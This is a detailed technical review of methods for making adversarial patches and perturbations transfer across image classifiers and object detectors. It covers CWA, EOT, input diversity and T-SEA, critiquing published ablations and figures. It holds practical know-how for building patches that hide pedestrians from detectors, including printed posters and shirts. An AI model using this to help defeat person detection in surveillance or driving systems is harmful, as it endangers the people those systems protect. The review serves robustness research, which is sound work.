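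The sequential steps come from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm. To see why they favour gradients that agree, imagine a patch with only two adjustable values, *u* and *v*, and two surrogates with these losses:

$$L_A=\tfrac12u^2-uv,\qquad L_B=\tfrac12u^2+uv$$

The average loss is ½*u*², which is lowest at *u* = 0 for any *v*. But for a given *v*, A's loss is lowest at *u* = *v* and B's at *u* = −*v*, so the two minima coincide only when *v* = 0.

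The patch starts at *u* = 0 and *v* = 1. A's gradient is (−1, 0) and B's is (1, 0), so they cancel and plain averaging stops. If the patch instead takes sequential steps of length 0.1, the step for A moves it to (0.1, 1). B's gradient there is (1.1, 0.1), or about (0.996, 0.091) after scaling to unit length, so the step for B ends at about (0.000, 0.991). The patch is almost back at *u* = 0, but *v* has moved towards the value on which the surrogates agree. Taking B first gives the same *v*.

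The movement is small because it depends on the square of the step length. It raises the dot product of the gradients from −1 to about −0.98, while their cosine stays at −1. Chen and colleagues prove that normalised steps raise the cosine, but their proof drops a term that is negligible only when the gradients are almost unrelated.

Their proof also assumes very short inner steps, but on images they set the step length to 50, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A gradient of length 1 spread over 224 × 224 × 3 values averages about 0.0026 per value, so one step would change a typical value by about 0.13. No value may change by more than 16/255, or about 0.063, so clipping must have removed much of the movement.

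CWA barely changed the measured agreement between gradients. Compared with a standard attack with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction, CWA raised the average cosine similarity between surrogates' gradients from 0.185 to 0.193, and between the gradients of surrogates and held-out models from 0.024 to 0.032. Better alignment may partly explain CWA's gains, but these differences are too small for it to be a convincing explanation alone.

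### Which step helps on classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on classifiers by making faint changes to 1,000 images. In one experiment, all four surrogates were ordinary ResNets. The table shows the average attack success rate for each type of held-out model.

| Held-out models | Momentum only | With uphill step | With sequential steps | With both (CWA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
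| 12 convolutional networks | 85.9% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| 3 transformers | 58.3% | 67.7% | 55.0% | 53.1% |
| 8 adversarially trained networks | 34.8% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.7% |

On convolutional networks, which resemble the four ResNet surrogates, the sequential steps gained 9 points, and adding the uphill step gave no further improvement. On transformers, which may not share a weakness common to the ResNets, the uphill step alone gained 9 points, but the sequential steps made the attack weaker than momentum alone.

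The results on hardened models changed when Chen and colleagues added two adversarially trained networks to the surrogates. A basic attack on the averaged logits, without momentum, succeeded on the same eight hardened models 29.8% of the time. Adding the uphill step raised this to 36.5%, adding the sequential steps instead raised it to 73.6%, and using both raised it to 76.5%. But on 16 ordinary models, using both succeeded 85.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the sequential steps alone.

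Chen and colleagues attribute the large gain to CWA preventing most surrogates from outweighing the information from a useful minority. That is plausible, but scaling every gradient to length 1 could have the same effect without searching for a common weakness. They don't test an attack that only averages the scaled gradients.

### The detector patches

For detectors, Chen and colleagues trained universal patches on the INRIA person images with YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 as surrogates. They followed the tuned AdvPatch settings from *T-SEA*, including the image size, learning rate and patch-pasting method. They compared the CWA patches with patches trained on each surrogate alone and on the average of the two surrogates' losses.

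The table gives mAP on the test images, with a dagger where the detector was a surrogate. The published average covers all eight detectors. The six-detector average leaves out both surrogates for every patch, so it compares all four patches on the same held-out detectors.

| Detector | YOLOv3 only | YOLOv5 only | Both, averaged loss | Both, CWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 12.35† | 34.17 | 8.08† | 2.32† |
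| YOLOv5 | 69.21 | 7.98† | 19.21† | 2.06† |
| YOLOv2 | 54.63 | 30.45 | 25.84 | 6.59 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 53.99 | 33.26 | 38.50 | 8.44 |
| YOLOv4 | 58.20 | 53.55 | 47.22 | 11.07 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 53.38 | 54.54 | 43.50 | 8.33 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.81 | 37.87 | 34.41 | 14.41 |
| SSD | 58.13 | 37.00 | 35.04 | 25.56 |
| Published average of eight | 51.34 | 36.10 | 31.48 | 9.85 |
| **Average of six held-out** | **54.9** | **41.1** | **37.4** | **12.4** |

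Averaging the losses improved on the better single surrogate by less than 4 points, and did worse on YOLOv3-tiny. With the same two surrogates, CWA improved on the averaged loss by another 25 points. Retraining networks shifted scores by only 5 to 10 points in Wu and colleagues' tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Most of the gain was on models related to the surrogates. Compared with averaging, CWA lowered mAP by an average of 30 points on the four held-out YOLO models, 20 on Faster R-CNN and 9.5 on SSD. Weighting the three detector families equally gives an average gain of about 20 points.

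Training on a single surrogate may be enough to achieve most of CWA's transferability. CWA beat the T-SEA patch that Huang and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 alone by only 3 points on Faster R-CNN and 5 on SSD. Chen and colleagues don't compare CWA with the full T-SEA method, although the two papers share an author, Huanran Chen.

CWA was also much stronger on its surrogates than the patches trained for them individually. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that it generalises better to new photographs. It could also mean that the ordinary patches needed more training or a better optimiser, in which case some of the 25 points come from lower training loss rather than flatness or closeness. CWA uses twice as many passes per step as averaging. On classifiers, it still did better with half as many steps, but Chen and colleagues don't report that check for patches.

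The scores don't fit their suggestion that the averaged-loss patch relied almost entirely on YOLOv5, which they base on its resemblance to the patch trained on YOLOv5 alone. The averaged-loss patch was 11 points weaker than the YOLOv5 patch on YOLOv5 and 26 points stronger on YOLOv3, so YOLOv3 clearly influenced it. The surrogates may still have been out of balance, and CWA's scaled gradients would help correct that whichever one dominated.

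The appendix doesn't show which part of CWA matters for patches. Its ablations vary the three step lengths and remove momentum, but only on classifiers. Its one patch experiment uses all eight detectors as surrogates and reaches an average mAP of 4.69, which Chen and colleagues report as 4.26 points better than averaging the losses. That implies a score of about 8.95 for averaging, so the gap nearly closes when every test detector is also a surrogate, a setting that measures only white-box strength.

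Each method has only one set of scores, with no measure of variation between runs. The YOLOv5 baseline gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' version averages 40.1 over the other seven detectors, about 8 points below the 48.25 in *T-SEA*, although it is unclear whether that score belongs to the tuned baseline. This gap is much smaller than CWA's lead over averaging, but larger than its lead over T-SEA on Faster R-CNN or SSD.

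### Later work on flatness and alignment

No one seems to have used planar detector patches to test a newer method that seeks flatness or gradient agreement across several surrogates, at least in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' work on vehicle textures. Their method makes the surrogates' gradients orthogonal and equal in length within each small square of the texture. It changes the gradients themselves, whereas CWA looks for a place where they agree.

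Two gradients of length 1 that conflict strongly, such as (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), sum to (0.2, 0.6), which has length 0.63. The transformation turns them into (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), which sum to (0.45, 1.34). This sum has the same direction but a length of 1.41. So with equal weights, the method strengthens the update in squares where the surrogates disagree and their gradients would otherwise nearly cancel. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' account, in which strong conflict shortens the step.

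The surrogates in their clearest comparison are a detector and a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. Replacing an equal-weight sum with aligned gradients lowered AP from 37.42 to 24.16 on a held-out DINO detector and from 41.22 to 28.84 on Cascade R-CNN. The surrogates perform different tasks, so their losses probably had very different scales, and equalising the gradients may account for much of the gain.

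Aligning the gradients within small squares of the texture also helped. With four detectors as surrogates, aligning them over the whole texture gave success rates of 70.95% on convolutional detectors and 73.72% on transformers. Using squares of 16 × 16 pixels raised these rates to 82.08% and 79.99%. Squares of 8 × 8 pixels brought no clear further benefit and took almost three times as long.

Liu and colleagues also adapted four existing ways of combining gradients to their textures. One was SMER, from *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), which perturbs the image using one surrogate at a time, much like CWA. They report that SMER oscillated violently and performed worse than their own method. They did not test CWA, so it's unclear whether CWA's uphill step and scaled gradients would have prevented the oscillation.

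Two papers use related ideas for other purposes. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) trains a universal patch against models that control robots from images and written instructions. An inner step adds a faint perturbation to each image to counteract the patch, and the outer step trains the patch to work despite it. The inner step resembles CWA's uphill step, but it changes the image instead of the patch. For vehicle textures, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) makes gradients orthogonal across camera viewpoints instead of across surrogates.

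For classifiers, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) argues that taking the uphill step and lowering the loss at the worst nearby point doesn't effectively flatten the area around it. Even a flat surface wouldn't guarantee transfer. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on the loss over unseen models with three terms: the loss on the surrogates, the sharpness of that loss, and the difference between the surrogate and target populations. Flatness reduces only the sharpness term. If the surrogates are all ResNets and the target is a transformer, the difference between populations remains, and reducing it requires more varied surrogates.

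## Random transformations during training

CWA looks for a patch whose loss stays low when its pixels change slightly. An older and simpler approach changes the patch or the image at random during training, for example by rotating, darkening or resizing it, and keeps a pattern that works on average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses these changes to keep a patch working when the camera angle, light or printing varies, while input diversity uses them to stop the patch from overfitting to its surrogate.

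A patch can gain one of these properties without the other. Resizing and padding the image greatly improved results on held-out architectures, but for faint perturbations of whole images. When tested on patches for face recognition, it mostly reduced transfer. Randomly changing the angle and lighting has improved results with printed patterns, but those experiments don't isolate the effect on transfer. Simulating cloth deformation made patches less effective both on screen and in print.

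### Changing the patch or the whole image

For a patch *p*, both kinds of transformation fit into one formula:

$$\min_p\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\;\mathbb E_{d\sim D}\;L\Big(f\big(d(A(x_i,\,t(p)))\big)\Big)$$

EOT applies a random transformation *t* to the patch before it is pasted into the image. The experimenter chooses the range of transformations *T* to match the conditions in which the patch is likely to be used. Input diversity applies a random transformation *d* to the patched image, including the background. With a fixed probability, *d* resizes and pads the image; otherwise, it leaves the image unchanged.

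The same transformation can serve either robustness or transfer. Shrinking a picture imitates a more distant camera, and it also changes how the patch lines up with the surrogate's internal grid. The two aims differ in how they are tested. An experimenter checks robustness by showing the surrogate new views of the patch, and checks transfer by showing the same views to a held-out model.

### One update with four random views

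For each photograph in a batch, the program draws a new rotation and brightness for the patch. Thys and colleagues, for instance, rotate it by up to 20 degrees each way. In an invented example with a batch of four photographs, one pixel of the patch has a value of 0.50, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The slope is how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

| Photograph | Rotation | Brightness factor | Slope at the pasted pixel | Slope at the patch pixel |
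|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 15° left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 10° right | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 20° right | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Backpropagation multiplies each slope by the brightness factor, because changing the patch pixel has less effect after the program dims it. (A real rotation also spreads the pixel over several image pixels, and their contributions are added.) The average slope is 0.05, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the pixel moves from 0.50 to 0.495. Training on the first photograph alone would have moved it to 0.59. Brightening the pixel helps when the patch is upright but hurts in the other three views, and averaging prevents the patch from relying on a change that helps in only one view.

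Input diversity changes the picture after the patch is pasted in. For example, it might enlarge a 299 × 299 pixel picture to 310 × 310 and place it on a 330 × 330 black canvas. The 20 spare pixels in each direction allow 21 × 21 = 441 possible positions. Some training steps will strengthen a pattern that depends on one exact alignment, while others will weaken it.

The standard form of input diversity uses one random version of the image per step instead of averaging over several, so it needs no additional passes. Universal patch training can often use EOT with little extra computation, since each photograph in the batch can have its own transformation.

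### EOT on printed objects

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT because ordinary adversarial images often stopped working after a small rotation or a change of viewpoint. EOT maximises the average log-probability of a target class over random transformations, with a penalty for visible changes to the object.

For flat images, the transformations were rotations of up to 22.5 degrees, scaling between 0.9 and 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time.

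They then trained textures for ten simulated 3D objects, with 20 target classes for each. Each training step averaged the loss over 40 rendered views, at least eight of them new. The textures produced the target class in 83.4% of random views, though the rate varied widely between objects.

Finally, they 3D-printed two objects. For these, the training range also covered camera noise, stronger changes in lighting and the printer's errors in each colour channel. In 100 photographs of each object, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82% of the time and the baseball an espresso 59% of the time. It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

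All of these results come from Inception v3, the classifier that supplied the gradients, so they show robustness to changes of view but do not measure transfer to other models. A wider range of transformations generally required a more visible perturbation. Athalye and colleagues note that EOT does not guarantee robustness outside the range of transformations used in training, and that some ranges are too wide for any pattern to work throughout.

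### Posters, shirts and simulated cloth

Wu and colleagues tested what random transformations contribute to a universal patch. They usually vary brightness, contrast, rotation, position and shear during training, but for comparison they trained one YOLOv2 patch with only resizing. They printed ten patches as posters and photographed them in 15 places, at two distances and two heights, taking 630 photographs including controls.

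The patch trained with ordinary transformations produced better AP results than one trained without them. But the advantage was smaller when Wu and colleagues measured success rates, counting a full success only when the detector drew no box for the person.

The two measures can diverge because a patch sometimes breaks one good box into several poor ones. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show examples in which mAP drops almost to zero although the detector still finds part of every person. None of the small boxes overlaps the person's true box enough to be correct, so in the AP calculation the person counts as missed and the boxes count as false alarms. Wu and colleagues saw many such boxes around people in patterned shirts. Some of the benefit of transformations in the poster test may therefore come from fragmented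 boxes rather than hidden people.

The photographs were also tested on several detectors, most of which were not used to train the YOLOv2 patch, so the comparison mixes transfer with robustness to printing and photography. Testing both patches digitally on held-out detectors would separate the two effects.

Wu and colleagues also tried to prepare a patch for folds in cloth by using thin-plate splines, which move a few control points at random and bend the picture smoothly between them. The patch did worse than the ordinary YOLOv2 patch on posters and also on shirts, where real folds should have given it an advantage. The shirt test used 360 photographs from ten places, taken from the front and back at two distances.

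They attribute this to the complicated deformations, which they say made training harder. They note that the patch also did worse than others in digital tests, before any printing or folding. That is good evidence that the problem began in training, but it doesn't show that the optimiser failed. A pattern that has to work under many distortions may be weaker on a flat image even after perfect training, as Athalye and colleagues' results with wider ranges suggest. It should still have helped on shirts if the simulated folds resembled real ones. Training the same patch for longer, and measuring its loss on simulated folds, would show whether poor optimisation or an unrealistic simulation contributed more.

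The imaging process may have weakened the patches more than folds did. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues put small paper patches on printed photographs of people and photographed these "paper dolls". The patches worked only slightly better than the large posters and much worse than digital ones, even though the printouts were faithful. They conclude that most of the loss came from imaging, including pixelation, compression and the camera's own processing. Rotating and darkening a patch during training does little to simulate these effects.

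Varying the photographs as well as the patch may help. A YOLOv2 patch trained on the INRIA images had high success rates on YOLOv2 in the poster test but transferred less well to other detectors than the one trained on COCO, which has more diverse scenes.

### Distance, blur and noise

A distant patch looks small and blurred, and a very close one may extend beyond the frame. *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks* (2026) addresses both problems by using a self-similar pattern, which keeps working at different scales, and simulating blur during training. The method reportedly has a high attack success rate on several detectors in digital tests and holds up under changes in lighting, motion and angle. These tests measure robustness, and the published summary does not compare results on held-out detectors with and without the simulated blur.

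In *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026), patches appear to become much more damaging when the image is also noisy. Kumar and Agarwal took patches from Pintor and colleagues' ImageNet-Patch benchmark and added three kinds of noise at test time. The results below are for four held-out classifiers with Gaussian noise, the ordinary random grain of a camera sensor.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and noise | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and noise |
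|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.70% | 60.85% | 19.65% | 7.04% | 27.72% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 78.06% | 51.62% | 6.86% | 4.49% | 30.73% |
| VGG-16 | 78.30% | 46.45% | 6.89% | 11.74% | 39.43% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.10% | 82.68% | 68.23% | 0.71% | 4.14% |

The accuracy figures lack a control with noise and no patch. On MobileNet, the patch alone leaves about 66% of the clean accuracy. If noise alone reduced accuracy to about 10%, the patch would do the same proportional damage with noise as without it, so the combination would have no special effect. Kumar and Agarwal's dataset contains 4,800 noisy images without patches, but they report no classifier accuracy on these.

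The attack success rates are more informative. ResNet-50 misclassifies 39% of the patched images but has an attack success rate of only 7%, so success apparently means that the model predicts the patch's target class, as in the original benchmark. Noise alone should rarely produce that class, so the rise from 4% to 31% on MobileNet suggests that noise weakens the evidence for the real object and lets the patch succeed more often. A noise-only rate for each target class would still be useful, because noise can bias a classifier towards a few labels.

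For object detectors, noise could account for nearly all the additional damage. Averaged over Faster R-CNN and four recent YOLO models, mAP was 41.9 on clean images, 38.2 with a patch and 23.3 with a patch and noise. The patch alone lowered mAP by less than 4 points, some of which may be due to covering part of the image, and adding noise lowered it by about 15 more. The patches were trained without this noise, so the experiment doesn't test whether noise during training improves transfer.

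### Input diversity on whole images

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) first argued for using random transformations to improve transfer, an idea they borrowed from data augmentation. At each step, they resized and padded the image with a probability of 0.5. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

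Their perturbations covered the entire image and changed each pixel by at most 15 out of 255. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with each of four ordinary classifiers as the surrogate, then tested the perturbed images on the other three and on three adversarially trained networks. Averaging their success rates over the four surrogates gives these results.

| Attack | Surrogate | Other ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
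|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 99.2% | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| With input diversity | 98.7% | 36.9% | 6.6% |
| With momentum | 99.3% | 41.4% | 10.7% |
| With momentum and input diversity | 98.7% | 65.3% | 18.5% |

Input diversity raised the success rate on other ordinary networks by more than 20 percentage points, with or without momentum, and lowered it on the surrogate by less than one point. Momentum gave a similar gain on its own. The two techniques evidently do different things, because using both gave nearly the sum of their separate gains.

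Input diversity also improved transfer from ensembles. Xie and colleagues used six of the seven networks as surrogates and held out the seventh. Adding input diversity to the momentum attack raised its average success on held-out networks from 64.4% to 78.2% for ordinary networks and from 21.6% to 42.8% for adversarially trained ones. Average success on the surrogates fell from 96.8% to 92.1%. As they raised the probability of transforming the image, transfer generally increased and white-box strength decreased.

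Another of their tests shows how hard it can be to separate the two aims. They attacked three leading defences from a 2017 competition, including one that randomly resizes and pads every image before classifying it. Input diversity raised success against that defence from 45.7% to 69.8%. Some of this gain is probably robustness in the EOT sense, since the attack was optimised using the same transformation that the defence applies. Against a defence that removes noise with a neural network, success rose only from 14.9% to 20.0%.

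Xie and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data have similar decision boundaries, and that an image that still fools a network after small transformations lies deeper inside the region of images that fool them all. They did not test this explanation.

### When resizing weakens the attack

Input diversity became a standard part of transfer attacks, but its benefit depends on the surrogate. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, again using faint perturbations of whole images. They tested 1,000 ImageNet images on four held-out classifiers with ordinary training and repeated the random attacks with five seeds.

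| Surrogate | Input diversity | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | ConvNeXt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 51.9% | 34.9% | 40.9% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 66.5% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 64.6% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | No | 86.0% | 82.3% | 68.6% | 66.9% | 76.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Yes | 80.9% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 50.7% | 65.7% |

The technique gained almost 15 points with the ordinary surrogate and lost 10 with the adversarially trained one, a pattern that held for every target. The adversarially trained surrogate gave the stronger attack with or without the technique. In a separate experiment, Jiang and Chen found that resizing did about four times as much harm as shifting.

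They propose an explanation based on gradient quality. A surrogate's gradient is a noisy guide to what will work on other models. Averaging over resized images removes some of the noise but also biases the gradient slightly. Suppose an ordinary surrogate's gradient has an error of 9, all of it noise. If resizing cuts the noise to 3 and adds a systematic error of 2, the total falls to 5. An adversarially trained surrogate has smoother gradients, with a noise of perhaps 1. Cutting that to 0.5 and adding the same systematic error raises the total from 1 to 2.5.

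Jiang and Chen's measurements support both parts of this account, but they present it only as a possible explanation. Their mathematical model assumes that resizing acts linearly on the gradient, which their measurements contradict. The effect also depends on the dataset. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the ordinary surrogate gained about 4 points when the program transformed images with moderate probability and almost nothing when it transformed every image. On CIFAR-100, the effect was within 1.5 points of zero and the reversal disappeared.

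If the same thing happens with patches, input diversity could weaken attacks on hardened detectors, the setting where *PBCAT* found hardened surrogates useful. Testing this would require running that comparison with and without resizing.

### A direct test on face-recognition patches

Results for faint perturbations may not carry over to patches. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested input diversity directly on patches. They trained a separate patch, shaped like an eyeglass frame, for each pair of face images, so the patches were not universal.

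Xiao and colleagues made the pattern in two ways. One adjusts the pixels directly, using momentum. The other, GenAP, adjusts the input to a neural network that generates faces, so that the pattern resembles facial features. They added both input diversity and gradient blurring to the pixel version but only input diversity to GenAP, which makes GenAP the cleaner test of input diversity.

The success rates below cover dodging, where the model should fail to recognise the person, and impersonation, where it should mistake the person for someone else. Each rate is an average over two held-out models and two sets of photographs.

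| Goal and surrogate | Pixels | Pixels, with input diversity and blurred gradient | GenAP | GenAP, with input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, ArcFace | 35.1% | 44.3% | 72.6% | 63.6% |
| Dodging, CosFace | 31.3% | 21.5% | 69.6% | 60.0% |
| Dodging, FaceNet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 28.6% | 16.3% |
| Impersonation, ArcFace | 24.8% | 28.9% | 48.6% | 42.5% |
| Impersonation, CosFace | 32.9% | 34.3% | 54.4% | 53.2% |
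| Impersonation, FaceNet | 19.3% | 17.1% | 25.2% | 19.3% |

Adding input diversity to GenAP lowered the success rate in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of about 10 percentage points in dodging and 4 in impersonation. Xiao and colleagues describe GenAP as performing similarly with and without input diversity, which understates the drop.

In the pixel results, the additions helped with ArcFace as the surrogate, hurt with FaceNet, and had opposite effects on the two goals with CosFace. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the additions helped overall, but they base this partly on tests with commercial systems, where the additions helped more consistently in dodging.

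The GenAP result may occur because the face generator already prevents much of the overfitting. Resizing would then have little left to correct but could still distort the gradient, much as with Jiang and Chen's adversarially trained surrogates. Xiao and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a universal patch without a generator might respond differently.

### Padding and augmentation in newer detector patches

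For universal patches, the recent technique most similar to input diversity is the padding in Cao and colleagues' P3A method. With a probability of 0.5, it places a training photograph on a canvas of 1,920 × 1,920 pixels without enlarging the people in it. A photograph of 640 × 640 pixels then fills a ninth of the canvas. Cao and colleagues do this to imitate high-resolution driving scenes, in which pedestrians look small, so their aim is closer to that of EOT.

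P3A nevertheless transferred better to unseen detectors than T-SEA, which already uses data augmentation. Each of eight detectors served in turn as the surrogate, and P3A gave a lower mAP than T-SEA in 53 of the 56 pairs of surrogate and unseen detector. The average difference over all 56 pairs was 9 points. P3A also did better by an average of 7.5 points on a stricter measure, the share of images in which at least one person has no overlapping box.

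But P3A also replaces T-SEA's loss. The new loss multiplies a box's confidence by its overlap with the largest person in the picture, so training concentrates on boxes that are both confident and well placed. The detector comparison changes both the loss and the padding, so either could be responsible for the gain.

*TriPatch* raises the same problem of attribution. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains the patch with a loss that lowers confidence, moves boxes away from people and interferes with NMS. Training also applies rotation, scaling, perspective changes, brightness changes and noise to the whole patched image. The stated purpose of these transformations is physical robustness, but they are applied at the same point as input diversity would be.

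TriPatch leaves an average mAP of 16.4 on the INRIA images across all 56 pairs of different detectors. Scores for particular surrogates are hard to interpret because the text and the table's labels conflict on which detectors were used to train the patches and which were the targets. Swapping the two does not change the overall average.

Yan and colleagues vary the number of training rounds, the patch size, and the loss terms and their weights, all on YOLOv5. They never remove the augmentation, so its contribution to transfer is unknown. Training with four random seeds gives similar results, which suggests that the method is stable but doesn't show why it is effective.

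Their comparison with older methods doesn't settle the question of transfer either, because TriPatch's scores there are white-box. On Faster R-CNN, they list AdvPatch at 39.41 and TriPatch at 28.40. Yet an AdvPatch that Huang and colleagues trained directly on Faster R-CNN reached a much stronger 8.62 on the same dataset, also using clean predictions as the ground truth. Differences in patch size or training could explain the gap, but such a weak baseline makes TriPatch's advantage uncertain even in the white-box setting.

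## Creating variety from a single surrogate

EOT and input diversity change the patch or the photograph but leave the surrogate unchanged. T-SEA (Huang et al., CVPR 2023) also makes random changes inside the surrogate and hides random parts of the patch during training. This gives one detector some of the variety that an ensemble gets from several. Part of T-SEA's advantage over AdvPatch comes from better tuning, and its patches did much worse when other researchers retested them.

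### Changing the image, the detector and the patch

At the start of each training step, the program crops and resizes a batch of photographs of people, flips some of them, rotates them slightly and shifts their colours. These changes are meant to stop the patch from overfitting to the 614 training photographs. Huang and colleagues keep them mild so that the pictures still look natural.

The detector then finds the people in the image. Before pasting the patch at the centre of each person, the program applies cutout with a probability of 0.9, covering a square around a random point in the patch with mid-grey. The square's side is 40% of the patch's, so it hides up to 16% of the area. The covered pixels get no gradient in that step, and the rest of the pattern has to hide the person without them. This should prevent the patch from depending on one small region. At test time, no part of the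 patch is masked.

Finally, the patched images go through a randomly altered version of the detector. The alteration, called ShakeDrop, works on residual blocks, groups of layers that compute a correction *F*(*z*) and add it to their input *z*. ShakeDrop rescales the correction:

$$z_{\text{out}}=z+(b+\alpha-b\alpha)\,F(z)$$

Here *b* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and α is a random number between 0 and 2. If *b* = 1, the factor in brackets is 1 and the block works normally. If *b* = 0, the factor is α. For an input of 2.0 and a correction of 0.6, the normal output is 2.6, but with α = 0.5 it is 2.3 and with α = 1.5 it is 2.9. In a detector with 20 such blocks and a separate draw for each, the chance that every block works normally is about one in a million. The patch therefore almost never trains against the unmodified detector, which should make the patch less able to exploit features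 specific to that detector.

The program draws *b* again for the backward computation but keeps the same α. It may therefore compute the gradient as if a block were at full strength, even though the forward computation halved that block's correction.

Yamada, Iwamura and colleagues (2018), in *ShakeDrop Regularization for Deep Residual Learning*, designed ShakeDrop for training image classifiers. They added the random switch *b* because scaling every block at random ruined training, with an error rate of 77.99% on CIFAR-100. Their networks were still learning their weights when the scaling was applied, whereas a T-SEA surrogate is already trained and frozen. Huang and colleagues centre α on 1, so each block's correction keeps its normal strength on average. In one of the two settings that Yamada and colleagues recommend, α ranges from −1 to 1, so it can reverse the correction.

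In the learning analogy, augmentation and ShakeDrop increase the number of training examples, and cutout reduces the flexibility of the patch. But the altered detectors all share the same architecture, training set and weights. Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch still worked after the detector was retrained, so variants of a single detector may keep many of its quirks.

ShakeDrop might also help by improving optimisation. Yamada and colleagues suggest that noise in the backward computation keeps training from getting stuck in poor local minima. If the same happens with patches, the patch should get stronger on its surrogate as well.

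### What each change added with YOLOv5

Huang and colleagues added each change separately to a baseline patch trained on YOLOv5, then combined all three. The table gives mAP on the INRIA person images.

| Training | YOLOv5 (surrogate) | Average of seven held-out detectors | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.39 | 48.25 | – |
| With image augmentation | 18.47 | 42.42 | 5.8 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 | 8.9 |
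| With cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 | 15.7 |
| With all three | 1.37 | 19.59 | 28.7 |

Cutout, the simplest of the three changes, gave more than half of the combined gain by itself. The separate gains add up to 30.4 points, only slightly more than the combined gain, so they overlap little.

Augmentation weakened the patch on its surrogate by 5 points, as one would expect if it reduced overfitting. Cutout and ShakeDrop instead strengthened the patch on the surrogate. The test uses new photographs, so they may have reduced overfitting to the training images. They may also have helped the optimiser find a better pattern. The loss on the training images would help to separate these explanations. If cutout improved the test score, a higher training loss would suggest that it reduced overfitting, while a lower one would suggest that it improved the optimisation.

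A test on 559 images from security-camera footage gives clearer evidence that T-SEA overfits less to the surrogate. On YOLOv5, the detector both patches were trained on, mAP was 38.07 with AdvPatch and 38.71 with T-SEA, so T-SEA was no stronger there. On the held-out detectors, average mAP was 34.08 with AdvPatch and 19.91 with T-SEA.

### How much came from tuning

T-SEA also changes AdvPatch's learning-rate schedule and patch size. AdvPatch lowers its learning rate when the loss stops improving, but Huang and colleagues found that a temporary plateau could cut the rate too sharply and leave the patch undertrained, so their schedule lowers it more steadily. They also shrink the patch during training, from 0.2 to 0.15 of the length of the person's bounding box, on the theory that a smaller patch has to use larger shapes, which survive resizing better.

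With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, they report results for AdvPatch, for a baseline with only these two adjustments, and for the full method.

| Detector | AdvPatch | Tuned baseline | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 5.66 | 3.61 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.26 | 15.32 | 4.48 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 18.07 | 5.50 | 2.41 |
| YOLOv4 | 48.49 | 18.58 | 5.68 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 24.44 | 13.39 | 7.75 |
| YOLOv5 | 43.38 | 9.77 | 6.91 |
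| Faster R-CNN | 39.27 | 29.73 | 16.38 |
| SSD | 41.28 | 23.82 | 20.55 |
| **Held-out average** | **36.46** | **16.59** | **9.16** |

Tuning accounts for about 20 of the 27 points. The self-ensemble steps gained more than tuning only on Faster R-CNN, where they added 13 points and tuning added 10. On SSD, the self-ensemble steps added only 3 points.

This split may slightly understate the self-ensemble's contribution, because tuning came first and left less room for improvement. In relative terms, tuning cut held-out mAP by 54%, and the self-ensemble steps cut what remained by 45%. Adding these steps to the original AdvPatch, without tuning, would show whether the order matters.

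It's also unclear what ShakeDrop did in this test. Its formula applies to residual blocks, which the standard YOLOv2 network doesn't have, and Huang and colleagues don't describe a substitute. The 7-point gain may come from augmentation and cutout alone.

The two tuning changes seem to depend on each other. In a separate comparison, mAP was 38.89 with the original settings, 35.38 with only the new schedule, 36.63 with only the smaller patch and 24.77 with both. Huang and colleagues don't say which surrogate or test detectors they used for this comparison.

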